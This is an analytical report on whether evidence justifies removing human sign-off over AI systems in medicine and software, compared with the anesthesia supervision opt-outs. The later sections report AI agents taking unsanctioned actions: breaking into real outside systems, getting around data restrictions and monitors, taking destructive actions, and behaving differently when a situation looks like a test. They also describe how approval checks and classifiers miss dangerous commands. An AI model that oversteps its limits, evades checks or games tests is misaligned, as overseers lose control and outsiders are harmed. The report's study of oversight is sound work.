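AusDoc's headline presents the 12 percent reduction as established, though the data are also compatible with an 18 percent increase. It reports a finding of "not much worse" as "better", much as press coverage of the anesthesia studies reported "no detectable harm" as "no harm".

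The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but it also needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been detected only after more than two years, and some might never have made the woman ill. The interval-cancer rate is therefore the better guide to what the second radiologist had been catching.

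Earlier results from MASAI showed a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to Femtech Insider. If workload means the number of readings, only one radiologist read the scans of about 88 percent of women in the AI group. In anesthesia, the drop in supervision billing that Munnich and colleagues found would amount to about 1 percent of cases. MASAI could therefore measure the effect of a change that reached most women in the AI group.

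AJMC (2026) reports that Gommers said the results potentially justify using AI to relieve radiologists. That seems right for programs like Sweden's that already use two readers. The results don't show that a program could drop the second radiologist without using the AI system, because the remaining radiologist had the system's scores and marks to work with. They also don't show that the first radiologist is dispensable.

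### Retinal photographs with no clinician's reading

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and regular screening prevents most of this vision loss. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system in any medical specialty to give a diagnostic result on its own. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see a specialist.

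No clinician reads the photographs at the visit, but a specialist still examines the patients the software refers. The specialist therefore checks a false alarm soon afterwards, but nobody checks a false all-clear until the next screening or until the patient notices something wrong.

In the original trial, researchers screened 900 patients in primary care offices. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the software detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. It also reports that the software could grade the photographs of 96.1 percent of patients. The trial measured accuracy and didn't randomly assign patients to the software or a specialist, so it couldn't show which saves more sight.

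*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. It adds that the maker, not the clinic's doctors, takes on the liability by contract. Wide use alone is weak evidence of safety, because a clinic where no one rereads the photographs has no way to notice the patients whom the software wrongly cleared.

In studies outside the original trial, the measured sensitivity of IDx-DR depended heavily on how disease was defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of the software in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System in the Netherlands. Three retinal specialists graded the same images under two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91 percent under one set and 68 percent under the other.

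Even when the software caught only 68 percent of cases, 97 percent of its all-clears were correct. The figures imply that about 77 of every 1,000 patients had the disease. The software would have cleared about 819 of the 1,000, including 25 who had it. An administrator who heard only the 97 percent figure could easily miss that the software had overlooked about a third of the cases.

Newer studies mostly test accuracy again. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a rival system, AEYE-DS, with expert graders in three studies of more than 1,200 patients. The paper's authors included staff of AEYE Health, which makes the system. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested IDx-DR and another system in Germany, and warned that missing or poor photographs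 and a poor fit with local needs are problems in everyday screening.

A Spanish hospital used a before-and-after design closer to the opt-out studies. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, developed a tool to help general practitioners grade photographs. The 2025 review reports that, among more than 42,000 patients, the practitioners detected more disease when they used the tool. When the tool graded without the practitioners, it cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter and missed no sight-threatening cases.

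The best argument for removing the clinician is that more people get screened. In a randomized trial called ACCESS, the AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and only half would make a separate trip to a specialist who never makes a mistake. The specialist finds 50 cases, while software that screens all 100 with 87 percent accuracy finds 87. Governors hoped for a similar gain in access when they opted out of anesthesia supervision, but researchers found little evidence of one.

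### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, to let its AI system renew prescriptions. The system went live in January 2026, covering 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

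A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database and then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and new illnesses. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

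Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physician review is supposed to decrease in stages. Physicians review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

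The office has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office has to approve the move to the next stage. However, Fortune (2026) had already described a threshold of 250 per category at the launch. The plans for the second stage are less clear. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will then check only 10 percent of cases, not all.

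Counting by group is an improvement, but one group can still contain very different drugs. The list of drugs puts common blood pressure pills in the same cardiovascular class as flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. If the groups follow those classes, flecainide could have been released from prior review after physicians checked 250 routine blood pressure renewals and no flecainide requests. The office later removed flecainide from the list. Even with no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent.

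After prior review ends in Utah, every prescription will still carry the name of a licensed physician, who will remain formally responsible for renewals they may never have read. This is nearly the reverse of an anesthesia opt-out, which ends the surgeon's duty to supervise but leaves the surgeon in the room.

### What Utah has measured so far

Doctronic reports monthly how many requests the system approved and denied and how often physicians agreed. It must also track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and report complaints and any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". That last requirement is weak, because a patient who falls ill two months after a renewal will probably go to a local doctor or an emergency room, and neither has much reason to tell Doctronic.

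About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A group hired to attack the system had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office judged the risk to ordinary users to be low, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

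In May 2026 Utah published five months of results from its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9 percent. The system referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to physicians, who considered about a third of those referrals overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

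A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had not approved. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two accepted the renewal. This second review could only raise the approval rate from the first physician's 91 percent, because it excluded the renewals already approved. A second physician would probably have rejected some of those.

It is also unclear what rate would have been too low, because the signed agreement lists physicians' agreement as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. Utah set one for a later pilot by Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medication. That system needs more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's system would fail that test at either 91 or 97 percent, though the two companies may count disagreements differently.

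When Fierce Healthcare reported on the partnership seven months in, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot had produced no evidence about renewals without prior review. The original term ended in October 2026, and the office could extend it.

In the fall of 2026, Utah also authorized Nolla Health's system to diagnose mild acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 daily after the system issues them, and then check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Acne creams are low-risk, which may justify the shorter period of prior review, but issuing a first prescription requires more judgment than renewing one.

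### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill needs a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician still reviewed every refill and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This addresses the concern about current patients, but not the concern about what happens when physicians stop reviewing refills in advance. The Medicare rule at least requires a governor to attest that they consulted the boards of medicine and nursing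 before opting out. Utah's AI office has since set up a working group with the medical board.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe, and warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much.

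The physicians have a professional interest, as ASA does in anesthesia. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the system should be compared with a busy doctor's hurried renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the state's reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. But physicians who all saw the same recommendation may agree with one another partly because they all followed it.

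### When reviewers defer to the AI system

An agreement rate combines how often the AI system is wrong with how often reviewers notice. Suppose 2 of every 100 recommended renewals are mistakes, and physicians catch both but also question 7 sound ones. They agree with the system 91 percent of the time. Now suppose 20 of the 100 are mistakes, and physicians catch only 9 and question no sound ones. The agreement rate is still 91 percent, but 11 bad renewals reach the pharmacy.

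Ending the sign-off would let through 2 more mistakes per 100 renewals in the first case and 9 more in the second. The reviewers in the second case are much less alert, but ending their review would harm patients more because the system they are checking is much worse.

To tell the cases apart, a physician could decide some renewals without seeing the system's recommendation, or the company could insert recommendations it knows to be wrong. The published Utah results don't mention either method. They also come from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

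MASAI gives some indirect evidence about whether radiologists deferred to the AI system. If they had simply followed its marks, false marks should have led them to call back more healthy women, but specificity was the same in both groups. A low risk score could also have made a radiologist less careful with a mammogram. The interval cancers suggest that any harm from this was no greater than the benefit of the system's help. We can't tell from the trial how many cancers the radiologists caught against the system's advice, or therefore how much the one remaining human reading contributes.

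In the Spanish study, general practitioners changed their answers with the tool's help and became more accurate. But someone who accepts good advice more readily will probably accept more bad advice too. A reviewer can therefore become more accurate on average but less likely to catch the system's mistakes.

### How the designs compare with the opt-out studies

The table compares the 2010 study of opt-outs with three of the AI projects.

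| | Opt-outs (Dulisse and Cromwell) | MASAI | IDx-DR's original trial | Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was randomized | Nobody | 105,934 women | Nobody | Nobody |
| How much practice changed | Apparently little; nobody measured lost supervision | One radiologist instead of two for about 88% of the AI group | Not tested | Physicians still approved every renewal at seven months |
| Measure of harm | Deaths and complications in insurance claims | Cancers that appeared after screening | Wrong results on photographs | Physicians' disagreement and reported incidents |
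| Who measured it | Researchers paid by AANA | Researchers with public and charitable funding | Researchers testing the product | The company's physicians, with state audits |
| Margin for comparison with the old arrangement | None | 20%, set in advance | None | None |

MASAI is the only one of the four that measured what happened to people after a human check had demonstrably been removed. Its measure of harm also didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI system, since a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent whether or not the radiologist agreed with the AI's score.

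The Doctronic pilot is better than an opt-out in other ways. It has a defined first stage, logs every decision and can stop at any time, whereas CMS accepted governors' letters without checking them and required no new records. But the pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would with their usual doctor. Utah could fix this cheaply by randomly assigning eligible requests to the system or a physician and tracking hospital visits in both groups.

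Serious harm from a renewal is presumably rare, so such a comparison might need tens of thousands of patients. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that this many could use the system in its first year. Until then, disagreements between physicians and the system are a reasonable early warning, as long as nobody assumes that a low rate of disagreement means a low rate of harm.

An AI system can also change after its evaluation in a way that a profession can't. More than four and a half years passed between MASAI's first enrollment and its final results, and a maker can update its software many times in that time. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that vendors may alter a system significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve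 more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. If it does so late in the first stage, physicians will have done most of their checks on a more cautious system than the one that later runs without those checks.

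## What usage data and incident reports show about AI agents

Many software developers have stopped approving each step their coding agents take, without waiting for a trial like MASAI. The companies that make the agents have published figures on how often users approve steps, interrupt the agent or turn off approval. Nobody collected comparable data on supervision after the anesthesia opt-outs. The figures are good evidence that practice has changed, but they include little about harm. Incident reports from 2026 provide some of that information, though in one case a company took months to learn what its own model had done.

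### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Until August 2026, the agent by default needed the user's permission for each action, but users could turn the requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, examined how people used this option. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for new users.

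Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when needed. The rates don't show whether they stepped in soon enough. The rates may also partly reflect who kept using the product, since users who distrusted the agent would probably have quit long before their 750th session.

Anthropic concluded that people give AI models less freedom than the models can handle. Part of its evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluation group, that a model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. But an agent can delete something important while completing a five-hour task, and an estimate of task difficulty wouldn't reflect that.

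By the summer of 2026, Claude Code's default setting was a poor indicator of how people used it. Users approved 97 percent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands skip approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

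On August 14, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and sorts it as safe or risky. Comparing harm before and after that date would have the same weakness as the opt-out studies, because many earlier sessions had no real human check either.

Other developers describe the same loss of attention. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the coding company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They probably do, but users can also reject a sound plan because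 they changed their minds about what they want, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many plans had mistakes.

OpenAI has published more about how much work people hand over to agents than about how they check it. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2 percent of sampled individual users of its agent, Codex, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour. Within OpenAI, the heaviest 1 percent of users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Doing that much in an eight-hour working day would require running seven or eight agents at once, about twice the number of operations that the busiest anesthesiologists in Burns's study covered at once.

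People still often intervene when AI agents work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks involved at least one human intervention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that humans remain involved as parts of AI research become automated.

OpenAI's figure counts a task with one brief correction the same as a task that a researcher steered throughout. It groups tasks by how long a person would need to do them, which is a poor guide to how much damage a mistake could do. It covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any that went wrong because nobody stepped in. It has no comparison group of similar tasks that agents did with no one watching. It also doesn't show whether researchers approved the work that agents did without any steering.

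Engineers who review code have more of it to read. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an October 2026 article on the French site Developpez.com, described a study of coding agents in which requests for review had nearly doubled and review times had risen 49 percent. Reviews could be taking longer because engineers are reading more carefully or just because code is waiting longer in the queue.

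### What a person's approval catches

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands in permission requests. Its research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

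Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the 97 percent approval rate, which would also be high if nearly every request were harmless.

The published counts show how often the two checks failed together.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
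|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers rejected 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and would have caught about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. The commands that the classifier missed tended to look harmless to people too, so the second check added less than the testers' overall catch rate would suggest.

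The result probably understates what a careful engineer would catch, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. An engineer whose customer database is at risk has good reason to read the command. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

The researchers chose the planted commands, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier catches Claude's own mistakes. Those may be harder to catch, since one company built both systems and they could share blind spots. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier initially missed 12 percent of synthetic attacks, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the test doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

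These permission requests are also separate from the sign-off an engineer gives before a change goes into a released product. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents run in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. A company can therefore stop approving each step without giving up the later review.

### Harm in approved and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real use. It had a model grade the worst harm, from 0 to 10, in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

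Users chose their own mode, so the comparison has the same problem as comparisons between anesthetists. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who were already doing so that spring would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group.

In an invented example, serious harm occurs in 15 percent of flagged sessions that touch a live system and 1 percent of the rest, whichever mode the user picks. If 38 percent of the manual sessions touch a live system but only 10 percent of the automatic ones do, serious harm occurs in 6.3 percent of manual sessions and 2.4 percent of automatic ones, even though auto mode does nothing to reduce it.

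Looking only at flagged sessions could also skew the comparison. If blocked commands tend to trigger flags, auto mode will produce many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, which lowers its percentage. Auto mode may well be safer than tired users clicking through approvals, and the planted-command test supports that, but the 6.3 and 2.4 percent figures add little evidence for it.

### Incidents that came to light months later

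Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude running commands on a server it should have left alone, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around data access restrictions. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Any harm from actions like these would mostly affect people outside the company. They would presumably have little reason to suspect an AI system, so the harm could take a long time to discover.

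A long delay in discovering incidents can make an unreviewed system look safe. Suppose an agent causes 6 serious incidents in the 13 weeks before a company stops requiring human sign-off and 13 in the 13 weeks after, one a week. Each takes nine weeks to discover. At the end of the second period, the company knows about all 6 of the earlier incidents but only the first 4 of the later ones, so incidents appear to have fallen by a third when they have more than doubled. The company could avoid this error by waiting another nine weeks, or by counting, for both periods, only incidents discovered within a fixed time after they happened.

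Some real delays are much longer. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January, which a check of the company's record in June would not have shown.

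Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as severe. This is fairly reassuring about incidents that leave an obvious trace, but less so about subtler ones, because Claude might miss the same things in a transcript that it missed during the task.

The rate of incidents depends almost entirely on which transcripts or test runs are counted. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in the 141,000 that Anthropic searched first is one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The testers had deliberately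 allowed internet access and removed the usual safeguards, whereas most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do such harm. A company that quotes only the lowest of these rates leaves out the circumstances in which the model is dangerous.

Low rates from routine monitoring also need careful interpretation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that monitors found a model called Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of its responses. At that rate, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 detected cases, plus any the monitors missed.

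### How agents differ from nurse anesthetists as a subject of study

Nurse anesthetists differ in training and habits, so one person's mistake reveals little about colleagues in other hospitals. Copies of an AI model don't differ in this way, so they can repeat the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Mistakes that copies make because of a shared flaw are called correlated errors. Because of them, a thousand runs can provide far less information than a thousand independent cases.

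Incidents can also share a flaw in the test environment. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the open internet by mistake. One outside partner had built all four tests. Fixing that partner's setup could prevent many similar incidents, while testing more models in the unchanged setup would mostly have reproduced the same failure.

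Agents can also influence one another. A growing number of researchers at OpenAI run four or more at once, counting the subagents that other agents start. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time could miss a failure that arises only when several work together. Nurse anesthetists also talk to one another, but a statistician can safely assume that what an anesthetist does in Kansas doesn't affect a patient's outcome in Iowa.

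Companies replace or add models faster than researchers can study them. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, 2026. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed part of the faster schedule to AI systems that help build their successors, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). A year-long study of users would probably produce results about a model that few of them still used.

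Results from an older model might overstate or understate the risk of a newer one. In one of Anthropic's tests, described in hugobowne's notes, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40 to 48 percent of the time. Evidence about Opus 4.6 would therefore have overstated the danger of Mythos Preview in that test. The next change may not be an improvement.

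Restricting one model can also shift work to other models. After OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model on August 7, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell 59.2 percent in a week, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Comparing errors before and after August 7 would therefore partly compare Astra with other models.

An agent's ability is also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to its September report, describes agents' performance in AI research as still uneven. The September report said agents were especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, to the point that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help, but still needed a lot of human steering on complex tasks. A hospital can reasonably expect a nurse anesthetist who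 manages hip replacements well to manage knee replacements too, but a company has less basis for assuming that an agent that repairs a server well can be trusted with the payment system.

Finally, a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests of extreme misbehavior. The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, so the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" for Claude Opus 4.6, which generally behaved better when it identified a possible test. The company thought its other methods still let it find important problems.

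A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic assessed in September, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, despite clear evidence that they were real. A model can therefore behave better or worse in tests than in use. People also tend to be more careful when someone is watching, but a nurse anesthetist is very unlikely to mistake a real patient for a simulated one.

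### What researchers can do with agents but not with patients

Companies can log everything an agent does and search the logs again when they learn what to look for. Researchers can't use Medicare claims from 2003 this way to find out whether a surgeon was supervising, because no one recorded it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over stored transcripts of recent tests. The monitors found several faulty setups that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

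The logs are also large. Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people over seven months, while Dulisse and Cromwell had 26,876 hospital stays after an opt-out. The larger sample helps only if someone also records what went wrong in each session, and errors that are correlated across sessions reduce its value.

AI researchers can run the same task repeatedly with the same model, whereas anesthesia researchers can't repeat an operation on the same patient under the same conditions. The UK AI Security Institute repeated tasks this way and found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in some runs but not others. Researchers could also rerun a task in which an engineer had corrected the agent, this time without the engineer and in a sealed copy of the system, to see whether the agent would have caused damage. This would address the main weakness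 of OpenAI's intervention figure, which doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

Randomization is easier too. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave everyone the same programming task. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot measured speed, not safety, but researchers could use the same design to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without human approval. Anthropic could easily have run such a test in August by making auto mode the default for a random half of eligible accounts and comparing the harm in each half.

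Testing reduced oversight also raises fewer ethical problems with AI agents than with anesthesia. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) argued that care without a physician might be too risky even to test. Anthropic's vendor could test how people responded to a dangerous command because the command did not run when they approved it. For work that affects real customers, a company can run the trial on a copy of the system or limit it to reversible changes.

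A complete log of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them, because a transcript can't show thoughts that the model never wrote down. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic expected that Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognized tests even where it hadn't written that it did. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so this problem could grow.

Outsiders also need access to the records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But other researchers can't check those conclusions the way Hannenberg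 checked Dulisse and Cromwell's, by recalculating from the published table.

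## What a study would need to show before human sign-off is removed

Before a company ends human sign-off for an AI system's work, it should show that serious errors would rise by less than a limit it set in advance. For a coding agent that makes a serious error in 1 percent of its changes, a randomized study would need between 39,000 and 134,000 changes in each group, depending on how the company assigns them. Large software companies could run a study of this size. A company can't use such a study to justify ending sign-off for work in which one error could be catastrophic, because that error could happen before the study had enough data.

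### Who has to prove what

In 1992 the Health Care Financing Administration kept its requirement that physicians supervise nurse anesthetists, citing "the lack of definitive clinical studies" and the risks of anesthesia. In January 2001 it dropped the requirement, still without definitive studies. When a commenter asked what had changed, the agency answered that it no longer thought Medicare needed to override state licensing laws for this one profession. The evidence was about equally thin both times, so the agency's starting assumption decided the outcome.

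AANA still tells the government that no evidence supports keeping the supervision requirement. Commenters who wanted proof of equal safety before the government relaxed the requirement argued that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence of safety when nobody has done an adequate study. In November 2001, CMS (formerly the Health Care Financing Administration) conceded that without clear research nobody could definitively document the outcomes of independent practice, but it still let governors opt out.

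Both arguments apply to AI. The case for dropping sign-off is that a check delays work even if it catches nothing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year and the average change doubled in size. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. The approval requirement adds risk if a security fix has to wait behind hundreds of trivial changes. The Medicare agency similarly wrote that states should weigh the risks of unsupervised anesthesia against the risk of patients dying because they couldn't get anesthesia in time.

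The case for keeping sign-off is that an agent's good record usually comes from work that people checked. A company that removes sign-off also saves the reviewers' wages, while its customers bear much of the harm from a bad change. Nurse anesthetists had been giving anesthesia for well over a century when the agency proposed letting them work without supervision, whereas a new AI model may be a few weeks old.

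The Medicare agency, however, ran into a serious problem with demanding proof first. It considered comparing supervised and unsupervised nurse anesthetists but concluded that it couldn't, because its own rule meant there were officially no unsupervised cases. It also rejected random assignment because patients would lose their choice of anesthetist. If a check can't be removed without data, and the data can't be collected until the check is removed, the check will stay in place permanently whether or not it is useful.

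The best solution is to put the burden of proof on the company that wants to remove human sign-off, and to let it collect the proof on work where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes a similar rule from aviation: the operator of a high-stakes AI system should assume that its certification has lapsed until they can show that it still holds.

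The strength of evidence needed depends on the cost of the check and the cost of an error. Suppose an approval takes an engineer 20 minutes at $100 an hour, or about $33. If a serious error costs $10,000, dropping approval saves money as long as it causes less than one extra serious error per 300 changes. If an error costs $1 million, the break-even point is one per 30,000. A company that expects million-dollar errors needs far stronger evidence and may be unable to get it.

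### A worked study

Suppose a company's engineers have to approve every change its coding agent makes, and 1 percent of the released changes contain a serious error, such as one that causes an outage or exposes customers' data. (The figures in this example are invented.) The company sorts tasks by difficulty before the agent starts on them, because a task looks harder once the agent has done it badly. Within each difficulty level, the company randomly chooses half the tasks to still require approval and releases the agent's changes for the other half without it. Automated tests stay in place for both groups, and the study excludes any action that can't be undone.

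Companies can run randomized trials inside a code review system. Meta did so in late 2024 to find out whether AI-written fixes slowed reviewers down, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the fixes. In a second trial, the fixes were collapsed on the reviewer's screen, and the slowdown disappeared. Those trials measured time, not defects, but the same software could randomly select which changes need approval.

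The company in the example sets its non-inferiority margin at 0.2 percentage points, or one extra serious error per 500 changes. It wants an 80 percent chance of passing if approval makes no difference, and at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing if dropping approval does as much harm as the margin allows. The number of changes it needs in each group is

7.85 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 38,850.

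With that many, the company would expect about 389 serious errors in each group. The study would pass if the group without approval had at most about 23 more errors than the other. Even if dropping approval really adds only 0.1 points, half of what the company said it would accept, the study has about a three-in-ten chance of passing.

The required sample depends heavily on the margin, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

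| Margin (percentage points) | Changes per group, assigned one by one | Changes per group, assigned in projects of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,200 | 21,400 |
| 0.2 | 38,850 | 134,000 |
| 0.1 | 155,400 | 536,000 |

This gives the company a motive to pick a loose margin, so it should derive the margin from costs and publish it before the study starts. If an approval costs $33 and an error costs $10,000, the margin would be about 0.33 percentage points and the study would need 14,000 changes per group. If an error costs $1 million, the study would need about 140 million changes per group.

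The last column is there because changes to the same program interact. If an approved change builds on an unapproved one that contains an error, both may fail, and the approval group will look worse than it should. To keep the groups apart, the company can assign whole projects, so that either all of a project's changes need approval or none do. But changes in one project share the same code and instructions, so their errors tend to come together, and fifty of them carry less information than fifty from different projects. With 50 changes per project and a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, the sample has to grow by a factor of

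1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45.

Even this doesn't cover correlated errors from a flaw that every copy of the agent shares, because adding projects only adds copies with the same flaw.

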